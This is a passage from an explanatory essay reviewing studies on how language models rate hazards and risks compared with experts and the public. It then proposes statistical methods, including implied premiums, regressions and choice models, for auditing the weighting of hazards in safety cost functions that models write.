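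Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program for comparison. For severity, it gives the top rating whenever the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist, and otherwise bases the rating on the difference in speed. Its rules for exposure and controllability are just as crude. Testing nine models with two kinds of prompt produced 18 sets of results. The program beat 12 of them on severity, 13 on controllability, none on exposure and 5 on the final level.

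These results cover one malfunction, and newer models may do better. Some of the disagreement may come from conventions that a model couldn't easily guess from three examples, such as how often a firm assumes its cars drive through fog. But an engineer who asked one of these models for a car's hazard rating would often have got the wrong level of strictness, and couldn't have corrected it by assuming that models are always too cautious.

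### Ratings without a rulebook

Most requests for a risk rating come without a table of definitions. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, asked 50 computing and security professionals to imagine they worked for a company checking a supplier's computer security. The professionals read the supplier's answers to 18 questions on topics such as backups and staff training, and rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. Five models did the same task five times each. The professionals' average rating was 3.60 and the models' was 1.94.

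Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. This assumes the professionals' ratings were right, which nobody can check because the supplier is fictional. The supplier's questionnaire answers were mostly reassuring, like those of real suppliers. People who have read many such questionnaires may have learned to discount reassuring answers, while a model that took them at face value would give low risk ratings. The professionals also disagreed with one another, and the standard deviation of their ratings (2.44) was larger than the gap between their ratings and the models'.

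The models ranked the answers in much the same order as the professionals, with a correlation of 0.81. For a specification with a single budget, the order and ratios of the ratings matter more than their average. The professionals gave 5.5 to the supplier's software inventory, which covered only 85% of its programs, and 2.9 to its well-kept list of user accounts. The models' averages were about 4.3 and 1.1. If an engineer used these ratings as safety costs, the first problem would be penalised 1.9 times as heavily as the second under the professionals' ratings and 3.9 times as heavily under the models'. So the models rated the risk lower overall, but their ratings would put more weight on the worst item relative to the mildest. Part of that difference may be an artefact, since averaging scattered answers on a scale with fixed ends pulls the results towards the middle.

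Models can also match the public's ordering. Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024), in *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*, used 210 photographs taken from a moving vehicle, each already rated for risk by about 650 people. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rated the same photographs. Its ratings matched the public's better when the researchers repeated the prompt, varied its wording and added information from software that detects objects in images, and the final correlation was 0.83. A single answer to a single prompt, which an engineer in a hurry would use, matched less closely.

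Some researchers already use models' ratings to measure how severe a hazard is. For *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether robots and similar systems plan safely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 each scored the severity of hazards from 1 to 10. Their rankings were nearly the same (rank correlation 0.94), and the benchmark uses their average scores to sort hazards into four levels. As a check, people compared 30 pairs of hazards, and their judgements agreed with the levels in 93.3% of cases. Each pair came from two different levels, so people did not compare hazards that the models rated about equally severe. GPT-5.2 judged all the pairs from different levels and agreed with the order of the levels in 84% of them.

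An older comparison, *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, November 2023), found that ChatGPT 3.5 gave risk ratings that seemed too high. The model analysed six household products, including hammers, window blinds and fire extinguishers. It used a common engineering method that lists the ways a product can fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives the priority of each failure, so small exaggerations compound. Three scores of 8 give 512, while three scores of 6 give 216.

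Thirteen product safety professionals reviewed the results. They rated the completeness of the list of failures as good or better in about 79% of their assessments, but rated the likelihood scores as only poor or fair in about 70%. "They seem too severe and too common," one wrote. Another thought the severity scores were reasonable but the likelihood scores too high, and a third complained that a leak that could flood a house had received only a 5. The professionals didn't supply their own scores, so it isn't possible to calculate how far off ChatGPT was. Some of its advice, such as keeping fire extinguishers wherever people use whiteboard markers, was certainly too cautious.

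Models and specialists may also rank risks differently. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, asked five models to list and rank ten risks of using AI in a branch of lung medicine where doctors pass instruments into the airways. Every model's top two risks were technical errors by the AI or doctors' over-reliance on it. All five also listed the loss of doctors' own skills, but none ranked it above third. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 118 specialists had made loss of skills their top priority for research. But that survey was specifically about loss of skills, and a topic can deserve research because little is known about it, even if it isn't the greatest danger. The comparison is a reason to ask specialists before adopting a model's ranking, but it doesn't show that the models ranked the risks wrongly.

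### One question for 241 models

The largest survey of models asked about a single risk. In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that future AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question came word for word from a survey that 1,321 AI researchers had answered:

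| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. Part of this difference arises because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which removes some of the random variation. The study's reliability figures suggest that single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. The models also agreed on the most likely cause, naming loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, ahead of competition between developers, accidents within organisations and deliberate misuse.

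The typical estimate was 7.0% among the cheapest models and 13.2% among the most expensive, which are usually more capable. Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than those from American developers. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates varied less from model to model. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, although it raised the upper end of the range that models gave as plausible.

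No record can show whether 10% is right, but the spread of estimates shows how much disagreement is lost when someone asks models instead of people. A government that consulted 241 researchers would hear estimates ranging from negligible to more likely than not, while one that consulted 241 models would hear "about 10%" repeatedly.

The results of these comparisons are mixed. Models may be bad at estimating risk, or they may imitate experts, average what people have published, or share the public's biases. More than one of these could be true of the same model, depending on the task, and each would require a different correction to a model-written specification.

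### Plain incompetence

The car ratings are the best evidence that models sometimes get the facts wrong, because the standard fixes the weighting, the engineers largely agree with one another, and a few lines of ordinary code can outperform several of the models. A settled attitude to risk also seems unlikely to explain why writing out its reasoning would lead a model to dismiss far more hazards. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of AI in the kind of failure analysis that Collier and colleagues tested, likewise lists inconsistent scores as a main limitation of language models and recommends that people check them.

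Such errors can be mistaken for values, as the public's errors about fires and falls could be. Someone who saw only the level D for the car approaching a junction might conclude that the model was especially protective of pedestrians, when it had probably misjudged whether the driver could stop. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) raises the same problem with standard tests, which can't distinguish a model that misjudges a risk from one that prefers it.

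Claude and DeepSeek put the hazards in *CAPSafe* in almost the same order, and the five models in the security study all averaged below the professionals. Incompetence alone would have produced more scattered results. The models might share a misunderstanding, but that would also have a cause, and the text they all learned from is an obvious candidate.

### Imitating experts

Models come much closer to experts when they have evidence and a precise question. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapts the Delphi method, which the research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. In the original method, experts first give separate estimates with their reasons, then read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with a language model playing five specialists, and also had a model write the summaries.

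The researchers tested the accuracy of language models' estimates against published results showing how often various AI systems succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked the models to estimate it from the rest in a single round of answers. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true figures at 0.91 to 0.98 on three sets of tasks. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the average of the other results. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the tasks, the estimates largely stopped matching the true figures, so the models were using what they knew about those systems. The test covered only how capable the systems are, so it doesn't show whether the models can judge how much harm a system will do.

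Lorenz and Fritz used panels of language models to repeat three studies in which human experts had estimated risks, two about cyberattacks and one about melting ice sheets. The model panels agreed with the experts on most quantities and differed most where all the panels were uncertain, such as on forecasts for the distant future. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates differed consistently from the experts' on one question. The researchers read the models' reasons, found that the question was ambiguous, and got consistent estimates after rewording it. From the numbers alone, they could easily have mistaken the gap for a bias.

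*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports a similar match. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. But the total risk calculated from the models' estimates may have been too low, and unlike the experts' total, it didn't rise steadily as the AI in the scenario became able to do harder tasks. Modest errors in single estimates can produce a large error in a long calculation. If five probabilities are each 10% too low, their product is 41% too low.

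A more precise question is one likely reason that models came so close to experts here and fell so far below them when they rated the fictional supplier. "What is the probability that this attack succeeds, given this evidence?" has a definite meaning, whereas a risk of 3 out of 10 can mean almost anything. Lay people showed a similar pattern in the 1970s, when their estimates of annual deaths were closer to the experts' than their ratings of "risk" were. But a precise question can't be enough, since the car ratings had definitions too.

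Risk judgements still need evidence when a model is told to answer as an expert. In *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, Tamang (2025) took statements about the effects of climate change from a 2023 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, and compared models' confidence in each statement with the level the scientists gave in the report. OpenAI's models generally expressed more confidence than the scientists, and the gap grew when the prompt told them to answer as a climate scientist. *Climate in the Machine*, a doctoral thesis that reports the same comparison, also examines a model that did not exaggerate, so not all models do this. In those that do, the role seems to make them imitate how people imagine a worried scientist talks.

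An engineer's one-line request for robot penalties usually contains no accident data and doesn't define what the numbers mean. This makes it hard for a language model to imitate experts' risk judgements, and adding "you are a safety engineer" to the prompt probably doesn't help much.

### Averaging what people publish

Kauk thinks the models' 10% plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. The narrow spread fits this idea, because models that learn from largely the same text should arrive at similar averages. Also, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The idea would also help explain why models agreed so closely about the severity of hazards for robots, and why model panels in the cyberattack study seemed less diverse than human ones.

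If models do average, it isn't clear what they average. Their typical answer matches neither the researchers' median of 5% nor their mean of 16.2%. An average of text also differs from an average of people, because it gives more weight to people who write more about a danger and none to people who never write about it. Averaging also doesn't readily explain why more expensive models gave higher estimates.

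Published text can lean in one direction even when each author is careful. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* traces claims from the IPCC's technical summaries to its summaries for policymakers, and then to ten large American and British news outlets. It covers about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from reports published between 1990 and 2023. At both steps, the claims shifted towards the more severe end of the evidence, although they stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepts. If a model were trained on all these texts, its training data would probably contain the news versions far more often than the technical ones, and it would probably learn a more alarming picture than the evidence supports.

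This may not explain Tamang's result. Tamang's models were overconfident, whereas the shift in the news came mainly from choosing the larger effects within a range and less from making uncertain claims sound certain. The comparison of the texts is also somewhat circular, because language models scored them.

Averaging would make it less useful to compare drafts from several models, because five models that assign similar penalties to a fire may have learned from the same articles. It also hides disagreement among people. Some warehouse workers may consider fires twenty times as bad as trips and others only twice as bad, but a reader who sees a single number from a model can't tell that anyone would object to it.

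### The public's biases

The public's view of risk is available in text, and models seem to favour the kind of content that catches people's attention. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had an early version of ChatGPT retell material in a chain, with each retelling based on the one before. ChatGPT preserved negative and threatening details better than other content, as people had in earlier psychology experiments. If the same thing happens when a model draws up a list of hazards, a battery fire is more likely to be included than a worn patch of floor.

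A model can preserve a threatening detail without giving it too much weight, and the comparisons of ratings provide little support for a lay bias. GPT-4V's ratings of traffic photographs matched the public's, but Driessen and colleagues didn't compare them with experts' ratings. Road safety experts might have rated the photographs in the same order, in which case the match wouldn't show whose judgement the model shares. The model that put a slowing car at level D may have focused on severity and neglected probability, much as Sjöberg thinks people do. But that is a single case, and the same group of models dismissed many hazards that the engineers took seriously.

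In the security ratings, the models agreed better with senior professionals (correlation 0.82) than with less experienced ones (0.60), which seems to count against a lay bias. But the less experienced group had only 18 members, and its average ratings varied little across the 18 answers, so chance could account for much of the gap. Its members also worked in computing or security, so they are a poor stand-in for the public.

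People who dislike a technology tend to rate everything about it as bad, as the German survey about AI suggested. A model with the same habit should rate severe risks as likely too. In Marchi and Corbetta's lung medicine study, however, the correlation between impact and likelihood was slightly negative, at −0.16. This hints that the model lacks the habit, but it could also be a by-product of asking for a top ten. A risk that is both mild and unlikely never makes the list, so most of the mild risks on it are likely ones, which alone can push the correlation below zero.

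Human extinction should be the clearest test of whether dread inflates language models' risk estimates, since few outcomes are more catastrophic or less controllable. If it does, the models' estimates should be well above those of AI researchers. They are above the researchers' median but below their mean, so the comparison is inconclusive. The researchers may also feel dread, which could inflate their own estimates.

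Most of these studies could hardly have detected even a strong effect of dread. The car cases all involve the same malfunction, and a supplier's incomplete software inventory arouses little dread. The public and experts disagreed most sharply over hazards such as nuclear power and X-rays, which differ greatly in dread and for which experts have their own estimates of harm. Researchers have not yet published a comparison across such hazards of the penalties and limits that language models write.

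## How to measure the weighting in a model-written constraint

An auditor could measure the weighting by asking a model for the safety costs of many hazards, comparing those costs with expert risk estimates, and then varying the prompt to find out where the differences come from. Psychologists, economists and energy researchers already have most of the methods needed, though nobody appears to have combined them for this purpose. The test is only a proposal, and some of the studies it draws on give reasons to expect problems.

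### The implied premium

The basic measure is the implied premium, which is how many times more a specification charges for one hazard than for another, per unit of expert-estimated harm. For hazards A and B it is

$$\text{implied premium on B} = \frac{c_B/c_A}{h_B/h_A}$$

where $c$ is the safety cost per event and $h$ is the harm that experts expect from one event. A premium of 1 means that the costs are proportional to harm. Above 1, the specification gives B extra weight, and below 1 it gives B less weight than its harm would justify.

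Here are some invented figures for the warehouse robot, with the costs written by a model and the rest estimated by experts:

| | Trips | Battery fires |
|---|---|---|
| Events per million hours | 200 | 1 |
| Harm per event | 1 | 200 |
| Expected harm per million hours | 200 | 200 |
| Safety cost per event | 1 | 2,000 |

The two hazards do the same expected harm, but the implied premium on fires is 10 (2,000 divided by 200). Halving the number of either would prevent 100 units of harm per million hours, but halving fires would reduce the safety penalty by 1,000, while halving trips would reduce it by only 100. The robot could lower its total penalty by causing 1,900 extra trips to prevent one fire, although those trips would do 9.5 times as much harm as the fire.

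This calculation assumes that both costs count towards one budget. If fires and trips have separate budgets, the auditor should compare how many of each the budgets allow. Many specifications also assign a cost to an earlier event, such as driving close to the battery racks. For these, $h$ has to be the average harm that follows from that event. If one close pass in 10,000 starts a fire, a close pass has an $h$ of 0.02.

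The premium is only as reliable as the expert estimates. If some experts put the harm of a fire at 70 and others at 600, the premium on fires could be anywhere from about 3 to 29. An auditor should report that range, because a single figure would make the model's departure from expert opinion look more certain than it is.

A premium of 10 also doesn't show whether the model has the facts wrong or gives fires extra weight on purpose. To find out, the auditor can ask the model, in a separate conversation, how much harm each event does. If $m$ is the model's own estimate of harm, then

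$$\frac{c_B/c_A}{h_B/h_A} = \underbrace{\frac{m_B/m_A}{h_B/h_A}}_{\text{belief}} \times \underbrace{\frac{c_B/c_A}{m_B/m_A}}_{\text{value}}$$

Suppose the model estimates that a fire does 1,000 times as much harm as a trip. The belief factor is then 5 and the value factor is 2, so accident records could correct most of the premium.

The split assumes the model used its own estimate when it wrote the costs, but it may not have. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal workings of four models making yes-or-no medical decisions. The models encoded both the patient's risk and the costs of a wrong decision, but failed to combine them properly.

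### Dread or the size of the accident

Fires are more dreaded than trips, and each one also does 200 times as much harm, so comparing only these two hazards can't show which difference produced the extra weight. The model might weight hazards in proportion to harm and then multiply by ten for dreaded ones. Or it might ignore dread and raise the harm to the power of 1.43, which also turns 200 into about 2,000. A third hazard would help to tell these apart, such as a collapsing shelf that does as much harm as a fire but arouses little dread. The model would give it about 200 times the weight of a trip in the first case and about 2,000 times in the second.

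With several dozen hazards, an auditor can estimate both effects at once with a regression:

$$\ln c_i = a + b \ln h_i + g_1\,\text{dread}_i + g_2\,\text{unknown}_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $i$ is the hazard, and the last two ratings come from surveys of the public. The Basel Risk Norms, with trait ratings for 1,004 hazards, are an obvious source. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so each coefficient describes a multiplication:

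- $a$ is the overall level of the costs, which means little without the budget.
- $b$ is the response to the size of an accident. Doubling the harm multiplies the cost by $2^b$. If $b$ is 1, costs are proportional to harm. If $b$ is above 1, one accident that kills a hundred people costs more than a hundred accidents that kill one person each, and if $b$ is below 1 it costs less.
- $g_1$ is the effect of dread among equally harmful hazards. Each extra point of dread multiplies the cost by $e^{g_1}$. With a $g_1$ of 0.4, a hazard that people rate four points higher costs about five times as much.
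- $g_2$ is the same for unknown risk.
- $\epsilon_i$ is whatever remains. A large value marks a hazard that the model treats unusually, and somebody should look at it individually.

Subtracting the equation for one hazard from the equation for another gives the implied premium as a product. Apart from unknown risk and the remainder, it is

$$\left(\frac{h_B}{h_A}\right)^{b-1} \times e^{\,g_1(\text{dread}_B - \text{dread}_A)}$$

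If $b$ is 1.2, $g_1$ is 0.4 and people rate fires three points higher on dread than trips, the premium on fires is $2.9 \times 3.3$, or about 9.6. The 2.9 comes from aversion to large accidents and the 3.3 from dread, so the two contribute almost equally.

The main difficulty is that dread and harm are correlated, because dread includes the traits "catastrophic" and "fatal". A random list of hazards would therefore make $b$ and $g_1$ hard to separate. The auditor needs some hazards that are dreaded but mild, such as a tiny radioactive spill that injures nobody, and some that are severe but familiar, such as a coach crash. The coefficient for unknown risk may be even harder to estimate, since that factor barely appeared in the Basel ratings.

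Errors in the expert estimates can make a model that weights hazards only by harm appear to have a small positive $g_1$. If experts underestimate the harm of some severe hazards, the model's costs for those hazards will look too high, and the regression may attribute the excess to dread, because dread also rises with severity.

In the surveys of the 1970s, lay ratings of risk rose with dread and expert ratings didn't, so a clearly positive $g_1$ would look more like the public's judgement. But the survey respondents rated whole technologies, such as nuclear power, whereas a safety cost applies to a single event. A fairer comparison would be to give safety engineers and warehouse workers the same task as the model and fit the same regression to their answers.

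### Hiding the name

Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, tested how much a hazard's name matters when people already have the death figures. They asked 1,226 Americans to choose a mix of power sources for the country in 2050 that would cut carbon emissions. The options were wind, solar, nuclear, natural gas, and coal with or without carbon capture (Pacific Standard, *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*). Everyone saw the risk of death from each source, both overall and from a possible catastrophe, but only half saw the sources' names.

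People who saw the names gave nuclear power a share of the electricity supply that was 6.6 percentage points smaller. Abdulla and colleagues describe this as 40% less nuclear power than people would have chosen without dread. Pacific Standard instead reports that the fleet chosen without names was 40% larger than the existing one and would supply over 25% of the country's electricity. A drop of 6.6 points from that level is only about a quarter. Either way, the name had a large effect. Aversion to large accidents can't easily explain it, because the experiment removed nuclear power's label but not its catastrophic risk, as Abdulla (2018) stressed in an earlier presentation.

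Dread may explain only part of the effect, though. The word "nuclear" also brings to mind radioactive waste and weapons, which the death figures leave out, and some people may not have believed the figures.

The same idea works for a model if the auditor uses three versions of the prompt. These results are invented:

| What the prompt contains | Fire cost ÷ trip cost | Implied premium on fires |
|---|---|---|
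| Names only | 2,000 | 10 |
| Names and harm figures | 800 | 4 |
| Harm figures only | 300 | 1.5 |

Adding the harm figures lowers the premium from 10 to 4, so the model probably began with an exaggerated idea of how harmful fires are. Hiding the names lowers it further, to 1.5, which is the effect of the word "fire" and its associations. If the model doesn't know that the hazard is a fire, the remaining 1.5 can't come from dread of fires and must come from aversion to large accidents or from careless arithmetic.

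A model might recognise the hazard from its figures, so the auditor should use figures that don't match any well-known accident statistics. The model might also copy the harm figures into the cost column, whether or not the prompt names the hazards. The auditor would then learn nothing about dread, but would learn that an engineer could remove the premium by putting harm figures in the prompt, which is probably more useful to the engineer.

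### Specifications without graded costs

When a cost function outputs only 0 or 1, the auditor has to look at the edge of the unsafe zone, where the function begins to count the expected harm as too high. She can estimate that harm for each hazard and compare the estimates.

Suppose the robot must stay three metres from batteries and one metre from people. In simulations, a robot three metres from a battery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire, and a robot one metre from a person has a 1 in 20 chance of tripping her. With the same harm per event as before, the expected harm is 0.2 near the battery and 0.05 near the person. The function allows four times as much expected harm near batteries as near people, so the implied premium on fires is 0.25. Someone who looked only at the distances would wrongly conclude that the function was especially strict about batteries.

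Written rules have no costs to compare, so the auditor has to infer the weighting from choices. She can give the rules to the model that will control the robot and ask it to choose between two routes, one with more risk of fire and the other with more risk of a trip. After many such choices with different risks, she can fit a logit model, a standard formula for the probability of choosing one option over another:

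$$P(\text{route 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_1 - V_2)}}, \qquad V = -(w_F F + w_T T)$$

where $F$ and $T$ are the expected numbers of fires and trips on a route. The ratio $w_F/w_T$ is how many extra trips the model will accept to prevent one fire. If it accepts 500, and a fire does 200 times as much harm as a trip, the implied premium is 2.5.

Economists use this method to work out what people will pay for something. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, applied it to models that book hotels. The models made 240 choices between rooms in Hong Kong that differed in price, view, cancellation terms and other features. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the coefficient for price gives the amount a model would pay for it. In Hong Kong dollars, some of the results were:

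| Feature | People in an earlier survey | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

People would pay more for a hotel room's view than for the other two features combined, while all three models valued the view least. The human figures are only a reference point, since there is no correct taste in hotel rooms. But the method produces numbers that an outsider can compare and question.

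The study also found that the prompt's wording and the order of the options can distort those numbers. When Reusens and colleagues deleted a lengthy description of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails, the value Llama put on club access fell from 1,874 to 864 dollars. A battery fire could similarly get a higher penalty because the prompt mentions toxic smoke but gives no details about trips. Descriptions of hazards should therefore be about equally long. Their order should also vary, because some smaller models kept choosing whichever room came first.

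When the prompt described the guest as a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so no finite price for a view could explain its choices. The same would be true of a model that avoided fires whatever the effect on the number of trips, and the auditor should report that as an absolute priority. When the guest was a business traveller whose company was paying, the value Gemini placed on club access rose to 92,562 dollars, so a few words about who is paying, or perhaps about who owns the warehouse, can change the weighting enormously.

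*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) asked six models how much money would justify making a user wait, walk, go hungry or suffer an electric shock. The price of an hour's wait ranged from 0.20 to 11.09 euros. For a shock at half the user's pain tolerance, most of the models accepted less than 5 euros, GPT-4o required about 149 and Mixtral refused every offer up to 1,000. Some models rejected 1,000 euros for waiting zero minutes, apparently because the offer looked suspicious. Some also tended to reject offers of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 euros. An auditor should therefore include amounts that aren't round numbers, although model-written penalties will probably contain many round ones.

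If the auditor has access to the model's internal scores, she needs fewer repeated questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model has to answer with a single token (a word or part of one), the scores it gives the options work exactly like the utilities in a logit model, so she could read the strength of a preference directly from them. She would still have to vary the order and labels of the options, because the same study distinguishes making coherent choices about money and risk from being unaffected by irrelevant features.

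Finally, the auditor can test a trained robot. She should retrain it in several layouts where avoiding fires requires more and more trips, and find the point at which it stops accepting more trips to avoid fires. Counting its fires and trips isn't enough, since a robot may have few fires only because the racks are easy to avoid. Fires are also too rare to count reliably, so she would have to count close passes and multiply by the chance that each ends in a fire. The result describes what people near the robot will experience, but it mixes the written costs with the effects of training, so it would be a poor way to judge the model that wrote those costs.

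### Exchange rates between lives

Researchers have used forced choices to measure weightings much more sensitive than hotel views. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, over and over, for a set of 500 outcomes. They assumed that each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ with some random variation $\sigma$. The probability that a model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

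$$\Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a gap $d$ between the two averages has less effect when the variation $s$ is large. This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences ($x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$) less than 1% of the time.

To compare different numbers of lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country $X$:

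$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Setting two of these curves equal gives the number of lives in one country that a model values as much as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, about 10 American lives equalled one Japanese life. Asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people. Since a death does much the same harm in either country, that exchange rate is already an implied premium of about 10 on Japanese lives. (People in Japan do live longer, but not ten times longer.)

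The rate is very sensitive to small errors. If Japan ($J$) and the United States ($U$) have the same slope $a$, the rate equals $e^{(b_J - b_U)/a}$. With an invented slope of 0.2, a gap of 0.46 between $b_J$ and $b_U$ gives a rate of about 10, while a gap of 0.36 gives about 6 and a gap of 0.56 gives about 16.

An engineer also couldn't copy these utilities into a cost function. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000, whereas in a cost budget the ten-thousandth death counts as much as the first.

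Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, doubt that a model has a single set of exchange rates between outcomes. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no stated task. The models' rankings of 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. The ratios between the outcomes' utilities were much less stable. For the median pair, the largest ratio in the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, and for a tenth of pairs it was more than 20 times. The rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of 1.89.

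Some of the largest shifts are probably artefacts. Trhlik and colleagues divide one utility by another, with "no change" set at zero, so the ratio can vary greatly when the denominator is close to zero. This ratio also isn't quite the quantity that Mazeika and colleagues measured. The median shift is harder to dismiss, and it roughly indicates how much precision to expect. If the engineer asked for a safety memo instead of code, a premium of 2 on fires could disappear, while a premium of 10 would be more likely to remain. None of the five contexts involved writing code or regulations, so an auditor should measure the premium in the kind of document that people will use.

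A weighting that appears in forced choices may not affect a model's other work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) measured seven models' preferences over outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The preferences were coherent enough to predict 94% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know the promised outcome preferred the work written for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do their best raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%.

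This is evidence against treating the preferences as goals that models work towards. It is weaker evidence about safety specifications, where the weighting is part of the content and doesn't depend on how hard the model tries. A model that prefers saving Japanese lives might still write a higher penalty for Japanese deaths without putting any extra effort into the code, but an auditor can't find out from a questionnaire whether it does.

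### Languages, countries and models

To find a cultural weighting, the auditor has to repeat the test in several languages and for several countries. Cedro and colleagues translated their question about an hour's wait, with these results in euros:

| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
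| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

Tests of GPT-4o or Claude alone might suggest that Dutch speakers value their time most and Chinese speakers least, while tests of Llama and DeepSeek suggest the reverse. Real cultural differences should appear in roughly the same direction across several models, so most of this variation probably comes from how each model handles each language. The models are also old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

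The auditor needs to vary language and country separately, for example by asking in Chinese about a warehouse in Sydney and in English about a warehouse in Nanjing. If the extra weight on fires depends on the stated country and not the language, the model is using something it has learned about that country. That could be people's attitudes, but it could also be building standards or the distance to the nearest fire station, which affect the actual harm. The expert estimates therefore have to be local too.

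She can then fit the regression separately for every combination of language, country and model, and compare the coefficients. A model that is stricter about everything in one country will have a different $a$ there, so she needs to compare $b$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ to see whether it weighs hazards differently against one another. To call such a difference cultural, she would also need answers from people in both countries. If dread has a larger effect for Nanjing in every model but not among people there, the models may share a stereotype.

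Each prompt needs repeating too, perhaps ten times, or ordinary random variation could pass for a difference between countries.

### Do models have risk attitudes at all?

If models have stable attitudes to risk, an auditor could test each model once and predict the weighting in its drafts. One way to measure these attitudes is the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), a questionnaire for people. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) uses a 30-item version that covers ethics, money, health and safety, recreation and social life. It asks models how likely they are to do each activity and, separately, how risky the activity seems. The second question is closer to what a safety specification needs.

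In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models a 50-item questionnaire that asks how likely they are to do various risky things. On a scale from 20 to 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious at about 38, and the small Llama 3.2-3b was the least cautious at about 61. Scores changed little across five repetitions with six of the models, and the researchers concluded that models have "risk personalities".

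Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give a good reason to doubt this. A model may favour one end of the scale whatever the question, and repeating the questionnaire would only reproduce that habit. To detect it, a questionnaire needs pairs of items with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Meyer and colleagues model the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

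$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the middle of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the preference for high or low answers, and $k_j$ is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both examples has a response bias of 1 and no more anxiety than the midpoint of 3.

The researchers tested 56 models on 29 measures of personality and risk-taking. On the personality questionnaire, response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. On the risk-taking measures that allowed the comparison, models' profiles depended even more on the choice of items. The bias was smaller in the most capable models but didn't disappear.

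Every high answer in Zeng and colleagues' test means taking a risk, so a model that favours high numbers would look adventurous. It would look equally adventurous in every domain, however, whereas all 12 models scored between 20 and 28 on ethics and between 52 and 82 on recreation. This pattern is better evidence of a real difference than the total scores are, although it may show only that developers train models to refuse unethical acts such as cheating on taxes.

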